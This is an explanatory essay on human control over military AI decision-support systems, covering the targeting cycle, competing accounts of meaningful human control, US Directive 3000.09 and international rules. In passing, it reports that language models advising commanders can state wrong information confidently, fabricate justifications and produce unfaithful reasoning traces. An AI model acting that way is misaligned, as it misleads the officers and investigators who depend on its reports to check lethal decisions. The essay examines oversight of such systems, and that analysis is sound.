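# Human Judgement and Control in Military AI Decision-Support Systems

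## What the systems do and where people decide

A military decision-support system is software that gives analysis, recommendations or predictions to a person who then makes the decision. Armed forces have used such tools for decades. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) explains that older systems follow fixed rules, so the same inputs always give the same answer. For example, a program might use an aircraft's fuel and speed to calculate how far it can fly. Newer systems use machine learning, in which software derives patterns from large amounts of data. The United States, Israel and Ukraine now use these systems to help find and choose targets.

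A person still formally decides on each attack. The dispute is over whether that person exercises judgement or only approves what the software recommends. Settling it requires knowing what people and the software each do between the first detection and the strike.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, compare how the two technologies can lead to harm. An autonomous weapon that misclassifies a civilian as a combatant will attack the civilian unless something prevents it, but the same error by a decision-support system leads to harm only if a person accepts the output and acts on it. The user of an autonomous weapon decides in advance and in general terms, for instance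 on a type of target, an area and a number of hours, while the user of a decision-support system decides about a particular building or person.

Much of the debate defines a person's role by their position relative to a "loop" of detecting, deciding and firing. A person is "in the loop" if nothing happens until they act. They are "on the loop" if the machine acts by itself while they supervise and can interrupt it, and "out of the loop" if nobody can interrupt it. The same equipment can be used in more than one of these ways. Operators of the Patriot, a US air-defence missile system, fire at targets themselves in manual mode, but in "auto-fire" mode the system engages targets without them. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that a system's category depends on how a force configures and commands it as well as on how engineers built it.

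Nadibaidze and colleagues argue that having a human in or on the loop does not guarantee any particular quality of involvement. For example, an officer with only a few seconds and one button to press is still in the loop.

### Four kinds of component

The systems combine components that do different jobs and fail in different ways. The most familiar component is object detection, in which a model trained on images labelled by people marks regions of new images and gives each a label such as "truck", usually with a confidence score. Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense began in 2017, needed thousands of people to label and curate its data. Its first purpose was to process drone video from the Middle East, which analysts had previously watched by eye. By 2019 there were more than 4 million hours of this video. A detector's label describes what an object looks like, but doesn't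 establish who owns a truck or what it carries.

Data fusion combines reports from different sources, such as satellite images, infrared sensors and intercepted communications, and links them to one object or person on a map. This saves analysts a lot of manual comparison. It can also wrongly link two people who share a phone, or an old record and a building whose use has since changed.

Scoring and ranking software estimates how closely a person or place resembles known examples and sorts the results. Skynet, a US National Security Agency program, reportedly processed phone records from Pakistan and scored each person, giving high scores to suspected couriers of terrorist organisations. Such a score measures similarity in travel and calling habits, and somebody still has to infer from it that the person carries messages for an armed group. Blanchard and Bruun observe that ranking also influences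 which potential targets the user sees at all.

Staff can use language models to summarise intelligence or propose plans. One US start-up has advertised a chatbot, purportedly trained on military doctrine and the law of war, to help choose a munition to destroy a target. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) warns commanders that these models can present incorrect information confidently and fabricate justifications for it. The fabricated justifications are the harder problem for anyone checking the output, because people ordinarily test a recommendation by asking for the reasons behind it.

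Researchers also sort the systems by whether they describe a situation, make predictions or prescribe a course of action, though many do more than one of these. A system's function affects how easily people can check its output. An analyst can check a detected truck against the image, but has no comparable way to check a forecast of what an enemy commander intends.

### The systems named most often

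Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, grew out of Project Maven and is now the US military's main AI-enabled targeting and planning software. It combines many data feeds on one display, where yellow boxes might mark potential targets and blue boxes no-strike zones. Once a person approves a target, the system can send the details and the firing order to an artillery unit. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that the system had 20,000 active users by 2025 and licences at every US combatant command by early 2026. It also reports that in 2022 the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used 20 people to do the targeting work that had taken 2,000 in Iraq in 2003, but this comparison doesn't show how closely the 20 checked each target.

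Israel has used Gospel and Lavender in the war in Gaza. *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (Trabucco and Larsen, 2025) describes Gospel as combining live data from drones, satellites and other sensors to inform rapid targeting decisions. Lavender analyses patterns of behaviour to help identify combatants and high-priority threats.

Ukraine's defence ministry created Delta with NATO partners as a platform for managing the battlefield and planning operations. It gives commanders live maps and information that help them decide where to attack. As of September 2024, Nadibaidze and colleagues could not establish how often Ukrainian forces used it or with what results.

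### The legal duties and the targeting cycle

Three duties under the law of war govern every attack, whatever software the attacker uses. Distinction requires forces to direct attacks only at military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. *JP 3-60* (2018), the US joint doctrine on targeting, repeats the treaty test that an object must make an effective contribution to military action, and that its destruction, capture or neutralisation must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A house can meet that test while troops sleep in it but no longer meet it once they leave. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The duty of precautions requires feasible steps to reduce harm to civilians, such as verifying the target again or choosing a smaller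 weapon.

Putting something on a target list does not fulfil any of these duties. NATO's 2021 targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9*, states that calling something a "target" does not make it lawful to attack, and it requires a legal assessment before any engagement.

The targeting cycle is the series of steps by which a military sets aims, develops targets, approves strikes and assesses the results. *JP 3-60* divides it into six phases, which may overlap or repeat. The US Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026) still follows these phases. The table lists who acts in each phase and the current or proposed uses of software described by Blanchard and Bruun and by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. A "targeteer" is a specialist who develops targets, and a "weaponeer" is a specialist who matches weapons to them.

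| Phase | Who acts | What software can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives and guidance | Commander, planners | War games; direct support for setting aims is still mostly an aspiration |
| 2. Target development and prioritisation | Intelligence analysts, targeteers, validation board, military lawyer | Detecting objects, matching patterns, nominating and ranking targets |
| 3. Capabilities analysis | Weaponeers, collateral damage specialists | Suggesting weapons, estimating damage, mapping critical infrastructure |
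| 4. Commander's decision and force assignment | Commander, operations planners, lawyer | Allocating aircraft and munitions, drafting orders |
| 5. Mission planning and execution | Unit planners, aircrews, gun crews | Tracking targets, passing on approved orders |
| 6. Combat assessment | Intelligence and operations staff | Assessing damage, processing mission reports |

Most targeting work comes before the commander's decision. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence personnel do 85 to 90 per cent of it.

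### One target, from detection to approval

Suppose a detection model marks eight trucks in a satellite image, beside a warehouse on the edge of a town. An image analyst checks the image and could reject the detection, since the trucks may belong to a supermarket, but decides to keep it. Fusion software then links the warehouse to radio signals associated with an enemy supply unit, and a ranking tool puts the warehouse near the top of a list of possible ammunition stores.

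A targeteer now has to decide whether to open an electronic folder for the intelligence, operational and legal information about the warehouse. Under *JP 3-60*, the warehouse joins the list of candidate targets only when the folder meets set standards, so the person responsible for quality control can send it back for lack of evidence. The commander may also ask intelligence agencies to vet the target, which means checking what the building is really used for. The doctrine advises against requiring vetting for every target because the agencies lack the capacity, and an unfavourable answer does not limit the commander's authority to strike.

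Validation is a stronger check. A board assesses the warehouse against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which set out when and how troops may use force. It can refuse the target or accept it with restrictions, such as a ban on cluster munitions. If somebody discovers a clinic inside, the clinic belongs on the no-strike list of protected objects, and the case for attacking the building has to start again. A military lawyer advises on these questions. The lawyer's objection may well rule out the target in practice, but others make the formal decision.

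The warehouse then competes with other valid targets. One of the force's component commands, such as the air component, has to nominate it, and staff rank the nominations and draw a line where they expect aircraft and weapons to run out. A target below the line will probably not be struck that day, whether or not it was identified correctly. Weaponeers propose munitions, and trained staff estimate the collateral damage from each. They can report that no available weapon is suitable. If the expected damage exceeds the limit set for the theatre, the decision goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. *JP 3-60* rules out deciding by casualty estimates alone and requires a person to weigh them in judging whether the strike is proportionate.

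Finally, the commander approves, rejects or amends the plan. The warehouse is now one entry on a prioritised list, and the US air planning cycle usually handles hundreds of targets, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. The commander, who has the most authority in the process, may therefore have less time for each target than anyone else involved. After approval, planners and crews must still confirm the target's identity and location, and they may call off the strike if conditions on the ground change.

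In principle, many people could have stopped the strike on the warehouse, but how much protection they provide depends on whether they look at different evidence. The board, the lawyer and the commander all rely largely on the same folder. If the fusion software attached the wrong radio signals to the building, they can all reason carefully from the same mistake. Adding another reviewer of the folder would not catch it, but an analyst who went back to the original signals might.

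### Planned strikes and targets that appear during an operation

The warehouse was a planned target, handled through what doctrine calls deliberate targeting. The US air planning cycle for such targets takes 72 hours, so three or four days pass between guidance from higher headquarters and the strike. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that appear unexpectedly, or that planners knew about but had not selected for the current cycle. It usually happens within the current 24-hour period and has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Staff detect a possible target, confirm what and where it is, and keep it in view. In the "target" step, they check it against the commander's guidance, the law and the rules of engagement, estimate collateral damage, choose a weapon and obtain a decision. A unit then attacks, and staff assess the result.

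So most of the checks that were spread over days for the warehouse happen in one step. *JP 3-60* applies the same general standards of diligence to both kinds of targeting, but accepts that staff may know a dynamic target in less detail. An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons may find and engage a target with much shorter coordination and approval. Some cases fall in between, such as "on-call" targets, which staff prepare in advance and crews strike when the opportunity comes.

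Software could narrow the gap between the two. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco want to use it to shorten the 72-hour cycle. They also make a good argument that it would improve accuracy, because planners now keep much of the target data in spreadsheets and slides that become inconsistent with one another, and those errors can kill civilians or friendly troops. Media reports already credit Maven with a large part in the pace of Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 US campaign against Iran. Faster preparation could give reviewers more time for each target or more targets to review, and the software does not determine which.

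Reviewers can also misjudge the advice. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants, might lead a reviewer to accept the mistaken radio link to the warehouse. A reviewer might also dismiss a correct alert that there is a clinic inside the warehouse because of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject algorithmic advice that is good enough to follow.

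## Deciding what meaningful human control requires

An officer's signature approving a strike does not show whether the officer studied the target for an hour or only glanced at it. Telling the two apart requires a standard, and most people cite "meaningful human control", the demand that people have real, not just formal, influence over the use of force and responsibility for it. Campaigners coined the phrase for autonomous weapons, and writers have since disagreed about what it requires and how well it suits software that only gives advice.

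One example is enough to compare their accounts. Software ranks a building in a town first on a list of suspected command posts. An officer sees an aerial photograph, the label "command post", a confidence score of 92 per cent and two buttons, one to approve a strike and one to reject it. The officer has one minute to decide, and approves. In the unprepared version, nobody else has examined the building. In the prepared version, analysts and a lawyer have spent two days on it, and the officer has already read their folder and uses the minute to confirm that nothing has changed.

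### Article 36: information, action and accountability

Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons policy, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in *Killer Robots* (2013), a critique of the UK government. Ministers had promised that people would always control the operation of weapons. But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note called letting an unmanned aircraft fire using its own sensors "only a small technical step" and said this could be legal. Article 36 answered that somebody always sets some limits on a weapon's mission, so a promise of "human control" means little until the government explains what kind.

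The group listed three requirements for each attack. Operators and planners need adequate information about the target area, the aims of the mission, the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects, and the reason for suggesting a particular object as a target. A person must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result.

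A person who acts without the necessary information does not have meaningful control. *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (Article 36, 2013) gives the example of somebody who presses a "fire button" every time a light comes on and knows nothing else. Article 36 (2016) added that the technology should be predictable, reliable and understandable to its users, and that people must exercise their judgement in good time, because information about a place goes out of date.

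The officer's click is a positive action, and the military can hold the officer accountable for it. But the officer can't tell from a rank and a score why the software suggested the building, or from the photograph who is inside or what a bomb would do to the houses next door. The unprepared approval therefore fails, and would fail even if the officer had an hour with nothing but the same screen. The prepared approval passes if the folder includes the reasons for the ranking and its evidence is recent.

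In *What is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway*, written for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the international law scholar Lena Trabucco sees little new in the three requirements. Trabucco argues that the law of war already obliges commanders to gather this information, and that accountability matters only after an attack and has no effect on how the system behaves. The point about existing law is not a serious problem for an inspector, who may well find an existing duty easier to enforce. The claim about accountability is more doubtful, because people who expect to answer for a system have a reason to learn its faults before they use it.

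### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) bases its account of control on a philosophical theory of free will. In that theory, people are responsible for an action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone acting under a severe phobia fails the first condition, and someone acting under brainwashing fails the second. The paper applies both conditions to the whole arrangement of people, software and displays that produces a military action.

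Their first condition, "tracking", requires the arrangement to track the facts, so that it would report children at the target if and only if they were there. The condition covers what would happen in other circumstances, so a lucky right answer doesn't satisfy it. In their example, a program learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well, but only because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, and it would have called a husky in snow a wolf. The arrangement must also track people's moral reasons, so that the action changes when those reasons change.

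The second condition, "tracing", requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and also that others may rightly hold them responsible. The condition isn't met if one person understands the system and another understands the responsibility. For example, programmers might know the system's limits but regard its use as the commander's business, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the system. The result is a responsibility gap, which *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) defines as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible.

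An inspector could test tracking by changing one fact. Suppose the headquarters staff left the building last week and a family moved in. In the unprepared version, the photograph and the score might look the same and the officer would approve the strike again, so the approval fails the test. The prepared version passes only if work done during the two days, or the final check, would have revealed the move. Old intercepts would not have revealed it, however many there were. To test tracing, the inspector would look for a person who knows when the ranking tends to go wrong and accepts responsibility for using it. If only the manufacturer's engineers know, and they don't accept responsibility for the strike, even the prepared approval fails.

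This account is the most demanding and probably the most useful for designing exercises. However, it does not specify which moral reasons the arrangement should respond to, and people can disagree about those.

### Control across the organisation

Ordinary air strikes can also look like button-pressing. Merel Ekelhof, whose research drew on interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners, describes one in *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the law blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). An F-16 pilot sets out to bomb a military compound with GPS-guided weapons on a cloudy night in heavy rain. The pilot's briefing package contains a description of the compound, its coordinates, the aim point, the recommended weapons and an estimate of collateral damage. The pilot will probably never see the compound. Once the aircraft is within range, its computer suggests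 when to release the bomb and the pilot presses a switch. The pilot does not gather intelligence about the target or analyse the law at any point.

Ekelhof thinks it may be better to ask whether the military as an organisation controls its critical decisions than whether this pilot has meaningful control, because other people set the objectives, approved the target and estimated the damage before take-off. In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018), Ekelhof adds that new technology could increase the organisation's control by helping staff understand the situation better, though careless use could cause an unacceptable loss of control.

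An inspector would then ask who did what before the officer's one minute began. The prepared approval resembles the pilot's and passes. In the unprepared version, software found and ranked the building, and the approval fails because the officer's glance is the only human judgement about it.

Ekelhof's description of military practice is convincing, but a force could use it to excuse too much. For example, an analyst may leave the doubtful cases to the lawyer while the lawyer assumes the analyst has settled the facts. Article 36 sets a sensible limit. Information can come from many people and machines, but somebody must at some point bring it together and make an informed judgement.

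### The quality of the interaction

Ingvild Bode, a professor of international relations, doubts that anyone can neatly separate the person's contribution from the machine's. In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, Bode (2025) prefers to speak of "agency", the ability to make choices and act, which people and machines share in proportions that vary by situation. Bode warns that a person added at the end of the process may be "ornamental", appearing to have control but not really affecting the decision.

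Nadibaidze argues in *Do AI Decision Support Systems 'Support' Humans in Military Decision-Making* that, to exercise agency, people must be able to understand and reasonably foresee a system's effects in context, make a decision, and act on it in a way that preserves responsibility. They need time and space to deliberate to do this.

Habit can lower the standard for meaningful human control. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, traces how this happened in air defence. From the 1960s, designers gave machines more of the work because people reacted too slowly to low-flying missiles. Operators then had little to do until they suddenly had to act, often within a couple of seconds and with a system they might not fully understand. Bode finds that such difficulties contributed to the downing of three civilian airliners and to two friendly-fire incidents in Iraq in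 2003. States kept using the systems, and the smaller human role became normal. A force that routinely takes one minute to approve a building as a target could likewise come to regard one minute as adequate.

An inspector would learn more about the quality of the interaction by watching the officer for a whole shift than by examining one approval. The inspector would check whether the officer can see what the software ranked second and why, whether they can ask for another source, and how often they change anything. The prepared officer has much more agency than the unprepared one, who has almost no real part in the decision, but the software still had some influence if the analysts spent two days on this building because it was first on the list. Bode describes a spectrum without setting a minimum standard, so this approach is better for finding what is wrong with a procedure than for deciding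 whether to allow it.

### Time to think

*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) explicitly extends meaningful human control to decision support. Under its condition, decision-makers must be able to assess whether the system has perceived the world correctly, reach a considered and well-informed judgement about its recommendation, evaluate the likely effects of acting on it, and filter out bad advice, all of which takes time.

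They distinguish between inherent and induced shortages of time. A shortage is inherent when events impose it. A nuclear missile, for example, usually takes less than 30 minutes to arrive. AI might detect the launch sooner, but officers would then have to rule out a false alarm, which could use up the time gained. A shortage is induced when superiors press their staff to keep pace with the software, as journalists have reported from Gaza. Critics at a Washington hearing gave a similar warning about speed (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

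An inspector should therefore find out why the officer had only a minute. Buildings don't move, so the limit probably came from an order or a queue of other targets, and the commander could allow more time. If the enemy is about to launch rockets from the courtyard, the situation itself limits the time. The officer may then have good reason to hurry, but has no more control than if the commander had set the limit.

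The inspector also needs to know which checks the officer still has to make. Suppose it takes 40 seconds to compare the photograph with an earlier one, 30 to consult the no-strike list and 50 to read why the software connected the building with a headquarters. The unprepared officer needs two minutes to make all three checks, so that approval fails. The prepared officer may only need to compare the photographs and can finish in time.

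No fixed number of seconds would work for every decision. Just Security's *Defining meaningful human control* gives the example of a fighter pilot who has meaningful control despite having only seconds to decide whether to fire at an enemy aircraft beyond visual range. But the pilot only has to establish that the aircraft is hostile, while the officer must also judge what a building is used for, who is inside and who lives next door.

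### The American alternative

The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper for other governments, *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies*, it explained that its policy deliberately permits weapons programmed to make "decisions" related to targeting. A strict demand for human control might rule out such weapons.

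*The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) defends the American wording because it covers the full range of military AI and makes clear that people remain responsible however autonomous a system is. Kahn also argues that direct control can be dangerous. During a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, an F/A-18 pilot keeps their hands off the stick because the flight computer sets the angle better and manual correction makes a crash more likely. The pilot still monitors the launch and is responsible for it.

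Article 36 prefers "meaningful" to "appropriate" because "meaningful" expresses a general principle, whereas "appropriate" depends on the context, and because "meaningful" suggests human meaning rather than an administrative step. Heather Roff, who helped Article 36 develop the concept, considers the two phrases equivalent. In *Magnifying human confusion*, an essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Roff argues that meaningful human control was always about rules and processes, not physical control over a weapon, which nobody has over an arrow in flight. Scharre (2017), in *Remarks to UN on Autonomous Weapons*, likewise considers the choice of term less important than understanding why people should be involved.

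The two phrases could still lead to different decisions. If the building stood alone in a desert and the software had tested well on buildings of that type, a commander might reasonably find one minute appropriate even without a folder. In a town, approval without a folder would be hard to defend under either phrase, while approval with one would probably pass under both. The American wording is weak because it doesn't settle who decides what is appropriate. If the force that wants speed also makes that decision, the standard will restrain it very little.

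### Objections and replies

Many critics find "meaningful human control" too vague to apply. Ekelhof wrote in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* that "nobody knows what the concept actually means in practice". The UN's disarmament research institute noted in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* that people often don't specify whether they mean control over weapon systems, their critical functions or individual attacks. Roff recalls that Richard Moyes, who coined the phrase at Article 36, privately called it a "political concept" for getting states to negotiate.

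Article 36 replies that "appropriate", "effective" and "sufficient" are just as vague until somebody defines the elements of control. The law of war also contains vague standards. Commanders must judge proportionality even though nobody can state exactly when expected civilian harm becomes excessive. The accounts agree more about cases than about definitions. They all give grounds for rejecting the unprepared approval in a town, and differ mainly over how much preparation would make it acceptable. The objection is therefore serious for a treaty that contains only the phrase "meaningful human control", but much less so for an inspector who has more specific conditions to apply.

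Another objection to meaningful human control is that it assumes people judge better than machines. The law researcher Klaudia Klonowska made this argument on a panel reported in *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (Woodcock, 2023). Klonowska said the word "control" places the person above the machine and treats human judgement as independent when the software has already influenced it. The carrier launch shows that machines sometimes do better than people.

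But a reviewer can be useful without being better than the software on average. Amoroso and colleagues describe the reviewer as a fail-safe who can catch kinds of mistakes that people rarely make. Suppose the software is wrong about 10 buildings in 100, and a reviewer working alone would be wrong about 20. If the reviewer recognises 6 of the software's 10 mistakes but also rejects 3 sound targets, the review prevents 6 wrong strikes and 3 correct ones. Only experiments can show whether real reviewers do this well.

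Another reply is legal and doesn't depend on accuracy. At the same panel, the ICRC adviser Neil Davison argued that software which recognises the shape of a tank supplies only a technical proxy for the legal judgement of whether to attack it at that moment. That judgement includes whether the expected harm to a family next door is excessive, which engineers can't calculate the way they can calculate the best angle for leaving a carrier deck.

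Finally, a person in the loop can be blamed for a decision they did not control. According to Amoroso and colleagues, an officer who overrides the software will be personally blamed if that turns out badly, while an officer who follows it can blame the software, so approving is safer for the officer's career. But after a wrong strike, investigators will still find the officer's name on the approval. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Holding someone responsible without these is unfair and difficult to enforce in court.

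They trace responsibility to earlier decisions. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash but is responsible for choosing to drink and drive. Similarly, a commander who imposed the one-minute limit, knowing which checks it ruled out, may bear more responsibility than the officer who worked under it. Investigators can only establish this if somebody recorded who set the limit and what they knew.

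### Conditions an inspector could check

The accounts support five conditions. An approval counts as meaningful human control only if at least one person meets all five and judges the particular building before the strike. That person doesn't have to be the last one to press a button, so Ekelhof's pilot can rely on a colleague who met the conditions earlier. But the conditions can't be split among several people. If only the analyst has the information, only the lawyer has the time and only the commander has the authority, nobody controls the decision.

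| Condition | What the inspector looks for | The approval fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The reasons for the ranking, the age and source of the evidence, the civilians likely to be nearby and the expected weapon effects | The person saw only a rank, a label or a score |
| Time | Timed trials of the remaining checks, and the name of whoever set the limit | The checks take longer than the time available |
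| Competence | Training records, and a short test on how this system goes wrong | The person can't say when the ranking is unreliable |
| Authority to refuse | A written power to reject, delay or ask for more evidence, and the treatment of people who have used it | Refusing needs a superior's permission or damages a career |
| Record of reasons | A note from the time of the decision saying what the person checked and why they approved, with a copy of what the screen showed | The file holds only a click and a time |

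An officer who lacks the information and time to judge a target does not have meaningful control, whatever else is in the file. An officer who has both may have meaningful control, but an inspector shouldn't rely on documents alone to decide. A low rate of refusals proves little, since it could mean that the targets were good or that nobody was checking. A better test of whether the officer's judgement has any effect is to replay old cases with one fact changed, such as a clinic on the ground floor of the target building, and see whether the decision changes.

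An officer can meet all five conditions and still approve an unlawful attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that, on their own account, a commander who knowingly uses a system for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it and is guilty because of that control.

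## Finding which rules apply to decision support

An inspector who finds that an officer approved a strike based on software's ranking and score for a target will want to know which rule, if any, the force has broken. Governments have spent more than a decade writing rules for weapons that select and attack targets on their own. Few of those rules clearly apply to software that gives its results to a person, apparently because the drafters relied on that person as the safeguard.

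### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers the design, purchase, testing and use of autonomous weapons and of semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. It excludes cyber tools, unarmed platforms, mines and, most importantly for decision support, any system that is not a weapon system.

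The directive requires developers to test the weapons it covers in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The display must be easy for trained operators to understand, and the relevant staff must be able to audit the data sources. The armed services must certify that operators have learned what the system can do. Most autonomous weapons also need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this approval, but they still need the testing and training.

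Whether targeting software counts as part of a weapon system is debatable. The directive takes its definition of a weapon system from the Pentagon's dictionary, which includes the equipment and services a weapon needs to be self-sufficient. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon mentions showing potential targets to operators and prioritising selected targets, and a ranking tool does much the same. A lawyer could therefore argue that the directive covers software linked to an artillery battery. The more common reading is narrower. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, concludes that the directive does not cover software that analyses intelligence or recommends targets. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* finds it unclear where AI agents that plan operations and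 advise commanders would fall.

Suppose a drone's onboard software marks a truck on the operator's screen, and the operator fires. In another unit, a targeting program marks the same truck on an officer's map, and the officer sends its coordinates to a howitzer crew. Both face the same decision and could make the same mistake, but only the drone's display clearly has to meet the directive's standards.

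The directive also does not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones, as Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, though Congress has since legislated on notification of these waivers, in a provision listed in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase it does not define, but it does not require a "human in the loop". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted that "human in the loop" never appeared in the earlier version, and the 2023 text did not add it.

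The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. No new version appears to be public, so the 2023 text is still the one to use. In June, Senator Ruben Gallego asked the Pentagon how the update would prevent harm from targeting recommendations made by decision-support software, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). A new version could close the gap with one sentence on scope, or it could loosen the rules for weapons without changing how the directive treats advice.

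### Does existing law already fill the gap?

Rosen and Anderson-Samways think policymakers have neglected this software because they assume it preserves human judgement. They argue that it shapes decisions by determining which options people see. They want the directive to make a named individual accountable for every engagement that relies on AI-generated targets, and to require careful human review of each such target at every stage of the targeting cycle. They also want forces to keep the software's written reasoning. This record would be less useful to investigators than it seems, because language models can fabricate their justifications. Rosen and Anderson-Samways recognise the problem and suggest that the Pentagon buy only systems whose reasoning traces are faithful, but achieving this would take research as well as a purchasing rule.

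The Pentagon replies that the law already binds whoever makes the decision. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official said that operators and their commanders, not the software, are responsible for using AI tools lawfully. This is correct but incomplete. The duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions still apply to the officer, who can't use the software's choice of target as a defence. These duties don't need rewriting whenever the technology changes, whereas a new AI policy might be out of date within six months, Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS.

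The law of war mainly governs attacks. It has far fewer rules on who must test a ranking tool, what the screen must show or how much time the officer must have. Command responsibility does not supply those rules either. It makes commanders criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes that they knew, or should have known, their subordinates were committing. An officer who accepts a wrong ranking in good faith has probably committed no crime, so the commander may not be liable under this doctrine.

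A lawyer could make a stronger case under the duty of precautions. If a force knows that its software confuses clinics with headquarters, and still allows one minute for each approval when it could allow ten, it may be failing to do what is feasible to verify its targets. But someone usually has to make that argument after people have died. Directive 3000.09 requires weapons developers to produce evidence beforehand, and decision support has no equivalent requirement.

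In 2020 the Pentagon adopted broader principles that apply to all its AI. They call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", auditable methods, testing for defined uses and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. An inspector could cite them against a commander who approved a building in a town as a target without preparation. But they set no approval procedure, and a commander could claim to have met them in a way that would be hard to dispute.

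### Whether advisory software needs a legal review

An existing procedure, legal review of new weapons, might cover the software before anyone uses it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to examine any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" and determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol, but its own policy requires legal reviews of weapons, and Directive 3000.09 repeats the requirement for autonomous and semi-autonomous ones.

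The dispute is over whether advice is a means or method of warfare. Rosen and Anderson-Samways say it is and want the reviews to be mandatory. The opposing argument is that a target list injures nobody until a person acts on it, and that a force that reviewed everything that influences an attack would have to review its maps and radios. Another objection is practical: a careful person could use almost any ranking tool lawfully, so a reviewer who asked only whether the law prohibits the tool would nearly always approve it.

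The comparison with maps is weak, because a map does not mark a house as a target. A state could limit reviews to software that proposes or ranks specific targets, or estimates the civilian harm from striking them, and leave out programs that write up meetings. The practical objection is stronger, but it mostly shows that reviewers should attach conditions to their approval. For example, they might approve the tool for targeting ammunition stores in open country but forbid its use on homes unless an analyst has seen a recent image.

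ICRC bloggers also warn that AI can be unpredictable and its internal reasoning impossible for people to follow. A reviewer can still measure how often the tool mistakes a school for a barracks without following that reasoning. But the review would become less reliable if the supplier updated the model a month later or the force used the tool in a different war. Directive 3000.09 has a workable solution for autonomous weapons, which is to require a new senior review after substantial changes to the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures. A government could use the same triggers for advisory software.

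### International commitments

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* deals more directly with automation bias than any other international text. The United States launched it in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. It applies to military AI generally, including decision support. Endorsing states agree that people who use these systems, or approve their use, should have enough training to understand the systems' limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration also recommends "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews", without limiting them to weapons. It is not legally binding, and training is only part of the remedy because it doesn't give the officer more time.

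The UN talks have a narrower subject, autonomous weapons. States negotiate by consensus under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on arms that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. In 2019 they adopted 11 guiding principles. Under these, people remain responsible for decisions on using weapons and nobody can transfer accountability to a machine, but the principles do not mention automation bias. According to Just Security, disagreement over the definition of an autonomous weapon has helped keep the talks from reaching their main goals. The negotiators were due to report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. Because their mandate concerns autonomous weapons, a state could accept all their proposals without changing its advisory software.

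Blanchard and Bruun (2025), writing for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), observe that growing attention to decision support raises the question of where it belongs in these international discussions. One possible place is the UN General Assembly, whose resolution 79/239 of December 2024 covers AI in the military domain as a whole. States held informal exchanges on that wider subject in June 2026. Human Rights Watch's briefing for the exchanges, *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), described armed forces using AI in choosing targets and weapons and in judging civilian harm. The resolution affirms that international law applies to these uses, but it is a recommendation and does not prescribe any particular check before a strike.

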